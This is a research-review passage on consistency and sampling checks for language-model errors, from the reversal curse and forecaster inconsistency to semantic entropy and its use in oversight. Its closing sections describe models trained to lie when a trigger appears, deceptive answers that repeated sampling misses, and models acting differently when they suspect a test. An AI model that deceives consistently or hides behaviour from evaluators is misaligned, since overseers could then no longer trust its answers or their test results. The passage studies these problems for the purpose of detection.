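"The Reversal Curse" also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a parent in 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities. When given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Privacy training may have led GPT-4 to withhold some answers, but Llama models without such training had the same weakness.

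When the prompt itself states that A is B, GPT-4 can infer that B is A. The failure therefore has more to do with how these models store and retrieve facts than with whether they can follow the logic. It also shows that a model can fail a test of understanding because it can't recall a fact, rather than because it misread the question. These results come from models from 2023 and earlier.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

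Fluri and colleagues chose three tasks where people can't easily mark individual answers. The first was chess, using Leela Chess Zero, an open, superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%.

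Such large failures were rare, but random testing missed many of them. The researchers found up to nine times as many when they used a search algorithm to look for positions that would produce contradictions. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

For forecasting, they used four checks. One tested whether forecasts of quantities that can't fall over time, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, ever fell. Another tested whether forecasts followed Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows the share of strong violations, including those that remained when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

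| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule, which had a stricter check than the others. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides before applying their cutoff of 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 counted as a strong inconsistency. The last column is more informative, because it shows that the instruction nearly eliminated contradictions between a question and its opposite but didn't make GPT-4 more consistent on the other checks.

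The third task was making legal decisions. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This proves an error only if one accepts that extra crimes should never help a suspect, but that principle is easier to agree on than the right decision in any one case. A second model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact that most influenced the prediction reversed half of the "no violation" predictions, while rewording a random fact reversed only predictions whose probability was already close to 50%.

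### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that more consistent models are more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, using questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the analysis. They compared forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

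They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives both parties a 60% chance of winning an election and trades bets at those prices. A gambler could sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. The researchers used a more elaborate market in which prices adjust as people trade. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit in that market is

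$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, V is about 0.01, the threshold for a failed check. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is larger for the second pair because an error matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. These are the correlations for some of the ten checks, using questions from two prediction sites and from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

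| Check | Would always answering 50% pass? | Prediction sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and not too low | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
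| All ten combined | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass some checks by always answering 50%. Their formulas imply that such a forecaster would pass seven of the ten checks. The three it would fail had the highest correlations on the news questions, and two of them had the highest on the other set. This suggests that a check is a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by being noncommittal, though the pattern isn't perfect.

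Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations were slightly higher for the combined consistency score (0.62 and 0.49) and highest for a second measure of violations (0.85 and 0.66). The study had few forecasters. Because it compared them with each other, it doesn't show whether a single forecaster makes its largest errors on the questions where its answers contradict each other.

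Researchers built a forecaster from GPT-4o mini that asked itself related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate about real outcomes.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often assume that a student who can define a haiku understands what one is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference works for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong.

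The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible use as valid or invalid, and they call the correct one f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if their f equals f\*. A model has "Potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but its f differs from f\*. The name refers to the fake villages that supposedly hid poverty.

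*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply each concept they had defined correctly by judging whether examples were valid, writing an example that met certain conditions, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

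The tasks needed known answers because they used human labels or automatic marking, but two further tests didn't need them. In the first, the model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. In the second, it wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and marked its own answers. In one case, a model wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It then marked this correct answer as wrong. Even a reader who doesn't know the right answer can see that the model must have been wrong at one of the two steps.

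The published rates need care because the researchers doubled some of them so that guessing would score 1.

| Test | Published rate | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Contradicting its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking its own answers to new questions | 0.62 | 31% |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the doubling for making the results harder to read. The post halves the rates for all three tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues say that, of the three, they doubled only the classification rates. The post therefore understates the errors in writing and editing.

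The post's main objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the gap isn't unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so they can't show how large the human gap is. The post's author expects it to be smaller than 20–30% but offers no data. The researchers also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and the models' performance on further examples improved only modestly.

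A model can also fail to use a concept for reasons other than misunderstanding it. GPT-4o could tell that its lines didn't rhyme, which suggests that it had some of the relevant knowledge and failed to use it when writing. Earlier sections described models that similarly recognised right answers they didn't produce. The self-contradiction test is better evidence of a real inconsistency, but its results varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its own examples and o3-mini on about 1.5%. The study therefore shows that a correct definition was weak evidence of competence in models of 2024 and early 2025. Its broader conclusion, that tests designed for people are invalid for models, would need a comparison with people.

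### Removing the evidence for a right answer

Another way to test a right answer is to remove the evidence for it and see whether the model's answer responds. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, did this with eight models that answer questions about recordings. They mixed two or three sounds, asked whether one of them was present, and then deleted each sound in turn. They scored each recording by the margin between the model's two possible answers:

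$$M = \log p(\text{present}) - \log p(\text{absent})$$

The model answers "present" when M is above zero. In one case, the question was whether a recording contained a creaking door:

| Recording | Does it contain the door? | Margin M |
|---|---|---|
| Door and footsteps | Yes | 3.63 |
| Door only | Yes | 0.88 |
| Footsteps only | No | 2.87 |

The model's first answer was right, but it was more confident that it heard a door in a recording of footsteps than in a recording of the door alone. No cutoff for M could sort these three recordings correctly.

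The same thing happened with 6.3% of 18,911 right answers, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 15.6%. In 3.6% of right answers, deleting the relevant sound left M unchanged or raised it. In the other 2.7%, deleting that sound lowered M, but deleting a different sound lowered it at least as much. The rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the researchers made the other sounds louder, even among questions the models answered correctly at every volume.

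Zhang and colleagues describe their categories as patterns in the scores and don't claim to have identified what happens inside the models, so it would be too strong to say that 6.3% of the right answers came from the wrong sound. For 27.3% of right answers in the same study, the model still answered "present" after the sound was gone. In most of those cases, a stricter cutoff would have separated the recordings.

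The failures were concentrated in certain sounds. The worst fifth of sound categories failed 22.3% of the time and the best fifth 0.8%. Confidence did not explain this, since a gap of at least 17 percentage points remained among right answers with similar margins. In this case, comparing the two possible answers across altered recordings gave information that their margin on the original recording did not.

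### What a pass is worth

A model can pass consistency checks by giving the same wrong answer every time. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for all three wordings of the question. Elazar and colleagues showed the extreme case with a program that always gave the most common answer for a relation, so it was perfectly consistent but usually wrong.

They also trained BERT-base to give matching probabilities to all the candidate answers across different wordings. They used three relations for training and 25 others for the test:

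| Model | Accuracy | Pairs of wordings with the same answer | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Trained on consistency and text prediction | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Trained on consistency alone | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

Training on consistency alone made the model more consistent but destroyed most of its accuracy, much as training on majority votes can. Adding ordinary text prediction to the training prevented this. Developers can also train a model to pass a particular check. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The models did become better at recalling such facts, but passing the reversal check is no longer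 much evidence of whether they would pass a different one.

People fail such checks too, although there is little evidence on how often. Gu and Chen cite research showing that people have trouble processing negation, but say the effect is much larger in models. Elazar and colleagues say that people rarely contradict themselves as BERT did. Neither study tested people on its questions. One of Gu and Chen's questions asks whether cats are mammals, but states it with three negations. A person could get that wrong and still know that cats are mammals, so a single failure doesn't prove a lack of understanding.

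An older experiment gives a rough idea of how much evidence a single check provides about an answer. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-3 1,000 factual questions, then asked them again with "It must be" as the start of the reply. The model kept 83% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. Since about 35% of its first answers were right, a first answer that the model kept had a 57% chance of being right, which is not far from even odds. One that it changed had a 12% chance, so a change was good evidence against the first answer. As an error detector, the check has an AUROC of about 0.75 and needs only one extra answer.

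Newer models may keep to right answers better. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) inserted a made-up answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user argue for a different one. On a question about a ball rolling down a ramp, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort chose the best answer every time, whichever answers the researchers had inserted. GPT-4.1 chose it 47% of the time. The study used only two physics questions, so it can't show how general the improvement is.

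Passing a test is stronger evidence of understanding when the suspected shortcut would fail. Many models can beat guessing on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options, so they may be ignoring the questions. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain", and one question asks what some aerosols block while the other asks what increases moisture. A model that looked only at the options would get half of the 820 questions right. They ranked 12 models on these questions and on the original tests, and the two rankings put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. So the leading models did not rank highest mainly by ignoring the questions, although the rankings would also have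 matched if all the models had relied on the shortcut to a similar degree.

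## When agreement is false and disagreement is harmless

A measure of agreement detects errors only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Some wrong answers don't vary at all, and training can make a model's answers nearly uniform whether they are right or wrong. Disagreement can mislead too, because a question may have several right answers, or one right answer that a model gives at different levels of detail.

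### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted the errors of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by whether they recur. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. They then tested several detectors on a set that contained only consistent errors and on another that contained only errors that varied, each mixed with right answers. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two question sets:

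| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a classifier reading a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the consistent errors. The researchers selected these errors because all the samples for each one agreed, so their entropy should be close to 0, the lowest possible value, and a right answer can at best tie with them. Ties count as half, so if 90% of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.45. Two of the eight individual scores were slightly above 0.5, which can happen if the software computes entropy from new samples. The same selection helps semantic entropy on the errors that vary, because each of those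 had at least one sample that differed from the others.

The probability of the top answer also lost most of its usefulness, with its score falling from 0.75 to 0.56. This result is more informative because the errors weren't selected using that probability. When a model repeats an error, a user gains little by ignoring the alternatives and relying on the model's confidence in its top answer.

Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and consistent errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. If this pattern continues in stronger models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of errors.

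### Why misconceptions give stable answers

Training on text explains some consistent errors. If nine in ten texts on a question repeat the same myth, a model that matches its training text will give the myth a probability of about 0.9. Ten samples at temperature 1 will all repeat the myth 35% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the myth's probability rises to 0.99 (if each answer is a single token), and all ten samples agree 88% of the time. An obscure fact, such as a minor politician's birthplace, produces the opposite pattern. Few training texts answer the question, so the model spreads its probability over many plausible towns. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors like the birthplace, not myths.

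*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with classifiers that read a model's internal state, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions. On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while the classifiers had 0.80 to 0.94. The researchers conclude that models assert misconceptions with little uncertainty even though their internal states distinguish true answers from false ones.

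The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they trained on TruthfulQA answers marked right or wrong, and they judged answers supplied with the test instead of the models' own. Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA did much worse on other factual question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.69, perhaps because they had partly learned to recognise popular myths.

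Another experiment gives better evidence that the models use this information. The researchers found the direction in a model's internal state that separated true answers from false ones, and pushed the state along it while the model wrote. Pushing one way lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing the other way raised it to 63%. Random directions had no significant effect.

Semantic entropy was also close to chance in a test on a model's own answers to TruthfulQA. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B. On 200 questions, semantic entropy with entailment clusters had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51. On all 790 questions, the average token entropy of one greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.60. But token entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for this model in another analysis in the same paper, so its small advantage is uncertain.

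Searching for rival answers, as Aichberger and colleagues did, may work better on TruthfulQA than drawing more samples.

### Confident errors on facts a model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it gives correctly in other prompts. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time, both with greedy decoding and in repeated samples.
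2. They asked these questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Alice puts the questions to a less able student named Bob.
3. They took the wrong answers and measured the model's certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy.

For each measure, the researchers set the cutoff for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The problem was worse after instruction tuning. About a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors with the child's introduction had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty on wrong answers was as high in a 27-billion-parameter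 model as in a 9-billion-parameter one.

These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. When Llama answered trivia, with confidence measured by token probability, 27% of the questions with a confident error after at least one of the two introductions had one after both. For errors chosen at random, the overlap was 4%.

The story about Bob may lead the model to make mistakes, because a wrong answer suits a weaker student. The child's request provides no such reason for a wrong answer, yet the model still made confident errors. Repeating the altered prompt would often not have exposed these errors, but removing the introduction would have restored the right answer.

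### The same wrong answer from different models

If one model keeps repeating an error, another model may not make it. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this to improve error detection by having a second model read the first model's answer and training a classifier on the second model's internal state. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped, but a large one from a different family helped most.

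Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In one set of results, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

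*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 answered 160 of the questions incorrectly. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, only about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. However, a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of the answers marked wrong may be right.

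The low and high figures for overlap are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a second model is right on 80% of the questions where the first makes a consistent error, and repeats that error on half of the rest. The two models then share an error on 10% of these questions, but they agree on half of the questions that both get wrong. Models can also agree by chance on multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers. With four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones agree a third of the time.

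Models even agree about things that don't exist. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and mark one of four options as correct. The models then answered each other's questions, and their own, in new conversations. They picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a model wrote a paragraph explaining the concept before writing the question, the others picked the marked option 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph.

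The questions contained clues. With the paragraphs, for example, the marked option was often the longest. But the researchers found no simple rule that explained the scores, and they did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers themselves.

The models agreed partly because they saw the options side by side. On the questions without a paragraph, the researchers also checked which option each of four open models found most probable as a free reply. This matched the marked option only about a third of the time. The models may therefore share a sense of which option looks right more than they share invented facts. Either way, agreement between models is not good evidence that an answer is true, or even that the question has a true answer.

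### How post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training can also create agreement where a base model would have given varied answers. Liu measured this on the same 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples each at temperature 1:

| Model | Questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.6 |
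| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The effect is large in Qwen3 and small or absent in the other families. It also depends heavily on the clustering rule. Liu's main rule ignores meaning and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. For example, "the capital of australia is canberra" and "the capital of australia is sydney" share 26 of 37 pairs, or 70%, so they count as the same answer. With entailment clusters instead, the figure for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 falls from 28.5% to between 6% and 9%.

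Liu replies that entailment makes the opposite error, because it separates answers that make the same point with different details. That is plausible, but the character rule can't confirm it or rule it out. Answer length also affects the clustering. On 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200 reduced the share of questions with a single cluster from 32% to 8%.

Liu attributes the loss of variety mainly to direct preference optimisation, but the evidence for this is thin. In the Zephyr models, the number of questions with only one cluster rose from 0 of 200 to 3 (1.5%) after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 8 (4.0%) after preference optimisation. The average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage.

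*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also tracked diversity from stage to stage and found that no single stage explained the loss in every line of models. The Think line lost most of its diversity when it learned from example answers, while the Instruct line lost most of it during preference training. A third line, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94% of the base model's diversity.

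Some of this loss of diversity may be harmless, because a model's answers should converge as it learns to solve a kind of problem. After learning from examples, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school arithmetic, where it was 92% accurate, but 54% on geometry, where it was 50% accurate.

In a larger study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests with no single right answer and sampled 50 responses to each from every model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average embedding similarity between a model's own responses to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. The main comparison is between finished chat models,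 so it doesn't show how much of the similarity came from post-training.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study by Jiang and colleagues lacks a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller.

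The critics also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Of the responses Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the example makes models look more uniform than they usually are. A metaphor can't be factually wrong, so this agreement reflects only a strong shared preference. Training could create similar preferences for particular answers to factual questions, and those answers can be wrong.

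### What token scores recover when every answer agrees

When all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, the semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Among such questions, it therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and more samples help only if one of them falls into a different cluster.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, look for the missing information in the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 from the textbook example give the same probabilities as 11.2, 10.9, 10.1 and 9.5. The researchers propose that logits tend to be higher when a question resembles the model's training data, so their overall level may indicate whether the model has relevant knowledge.

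Their method samples n answers and groups them by meaning. It then computes a score for each cluster C:

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer i, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position t. A lower score means less uncertainty. Because the score uses logits, two questions whose answers agree completely can get different scores.

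This table covers only questions where all the samples had the same meaning. The share of wrong answers is one minus the precision reported in the paper, because a score that is the same for every answer has a precision equal to the share of right answers.

| Model and questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 44% | 0.67 |
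| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese questions | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE 21B, English trivia | 14% | 0.66 |

When a model's answers all agreed, they were right 86% of the time in one of these four tests and 56% of the time in another. A user therefore can't tell how likely such an answer is to be right without testing the model on similar questions.

Semantic energy recovers some of the missing information, but not much. Across all questions, including those with several clusters, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy, so some of the gain may come from information also available in ordinary token probabilities. On unanimous TruthfulQA questions, Liu got an AUROC of 0.60 from the token entropy of a single answer. The usual training loss depends only on probabilities and doesn't fix the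 overall level of the logits, so whether that level tracks a model's knowledge must be tested for each model.

### Disagreement without error

Answers can also disagree when none of them is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of a question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. Granite is the most common in the continental crust, while mafic rocks such as basalt dominate the oceanic crust. A model that gives both answers may have learned more about the crust than a model that always answers granite.

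The study tested six uncertainty scores with five models. On clear questions, high semantic entropy went with a high error rate. On ambiguous ones, the error rate was similar whether entropy was high or low. The researchers therefore trained one network to predict errors on clear questions and another for ambiguous questions, and combined their outputs:

$$\hat{c} = (1 - a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

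Here a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. When a is close to 1, the combined prediction relies almost entirely on the second network, which can learn to give disagreement less weight. Adding information about ambiguity raised the prediction–rejection ratio of some scores by more than 0.10.

The alternative answers were little help in finding the ambiguous questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 on the three question sets, and the number of different meanings scored 0.54 to 0.59. A classifier that used the model's internal state scored 0.73 on the set designed to study ambiguity. Ambiguity also affects tests that researchers treat as clear. About 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, are ambiguous by the study's estimate.

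Differences in detail also look like disagreement, especially in long answers. Liu took 30 questions for which an embedding method had put all ten answers into one cluster, and checked the answers with an entailment model. Only 19% of the answer pairs entailed each other. An entailment-based method would therefore classify the answers to many of these questions as disagreeing, although they often differed only in detail.

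For questions of taste, it is natural to compare a model's answers with the range of answers people give. Jiang and colleagues came close to this comparison by having 25 people judge each response or pair of responses. Language models' ratings matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the study didn't collect people's own responses to the requests, so it can't show whether people would choose the river less often than models do.

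This table gives a real case for each combination of agreement and correctness. The BSkyB dates come from Farquhar and colleagues. The Yahoo! error comes from Elazar and colleagues, who varied the wording instead of drawing samples. The other two cases are from Liu. A user who trusted agreement and distrusted disagreement would be right about the top left and bottom right cases and wrong about the other two.

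| | Answers agree | Answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model replied ten times that they pass through harmlessly. | Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. |
| **Wrong** | BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings of the question. | Asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, a model sometimes gave the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" and sometimes the historical "The Regulars are coming out". |

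## What the method can and cannot do for oversight

People now ask models questions whose answers no available person can check, because checking may take expertise they lack or more time than they can spare. An overseer then has to use indirect evidence, such as what the model answers when asked again, to decide whether to rely on the answer. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Collecting alternative answers is best suited to monitoring, because software can do it whenever a model answers.

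Semantic entropy suits oversight because it doesn't need an answer key. A classifier trained on marked answers learns only from errors that somebody recognised, so it fails on errors that human overseers can't identify, as Farquhar and colleagues point out in their *Nature* paper. Semantic entropy only compares a model's sampled answers with each other, so it also works on new kinds of question. It can flag answers that would convince most readers, such as the wrong drug target in the Sotorasib example. A system could then withhold the answer, warn the user or look for evidence elsewhere. The researchers describe the method as progress on "a portion of the problem" of scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks that people struggle to judge.

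### Counting the errors a check would find

An invented example shows how large that portion might be. A model gives 10,000 answers, and 500 are wrong. Of these, 300 are arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample, and 200 are consistent errors. A check based on repeated sampling catches 80% of the arbitrary errors and none of the consistent ones, but also flags 10% of the right answers.

| | Right | Wrong, arbitrary | Wrong, consistent | Total |
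|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 240 | 0 | 1,190 |
| Not flagged | 8,550 | 60 | 200 | 8,810 |

The check finds 240 errors, misses 260 and raises 950 false alarms. Only one in five of the 1,190 flagged answers is wrong, but the check is still useful because an overseer who reviewed 1,190 answers at random would find about 60 errors. Of the answers that pass, 3% are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

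More sampling wouldn't lower the error rate among passed answers much further. Even a check that caught all 300 arbitrary errors would pass the 200 consistent ones, and 2.3% of the answers it passed would be wrong.

The number of flags also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Suppose 100 of the errors were arbitrary and 400 consistent. The check would find 80 errors and miss 420, so 4.7% of the answers that passed would be wrong. It would raise 1,030 flags instead of 1,190, but a false alarm rate of 11.7% instead of 10% would bring the total back to about 1,190. Strong models may be closer to this case, because Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer arbitrary errors but about as many consistent ones.

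### False answers given on purpose

A model might also give a false answer because its training or instructions reward misleading the user. If it gives the same false answer every time, repeated sampling will miss it, like any other consistent error. Sampling might still catch a model that avoids the right answer without settling on a particular wrong one, since its false answers could vary. This won't work on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

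There seems to be no published test of semantic entropy, or any other sampling measure, on models trained to give false answers. The closest experiment, *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), tested stated confidence and token probabilities. Three open models rated each of their own answers on reported belief, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct, and on commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged.

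When the models gave deceptive answers, they often reported more commitment than belief. Low reported belief distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when the scenario pressured the model to deceive without asking it to. When annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

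Asad and colleagues also used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, which made the answers harder to detect. Repeated sampling would probably not help much either, because a model that has reliably learned a false answer will repeat it.

Results on models trained to lie are hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If training replaced the true fact with the false one, the model is making an ordinary consistent error, and a lie detector is right not to flag it, even though the user gets the same false answer as from a lie.

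### Models that suspect a test

Before using a check, an overseer has to estimate its catch rate and false alarm rate on test questions. These estimates may not hold in actual use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and current models often do suspect this.

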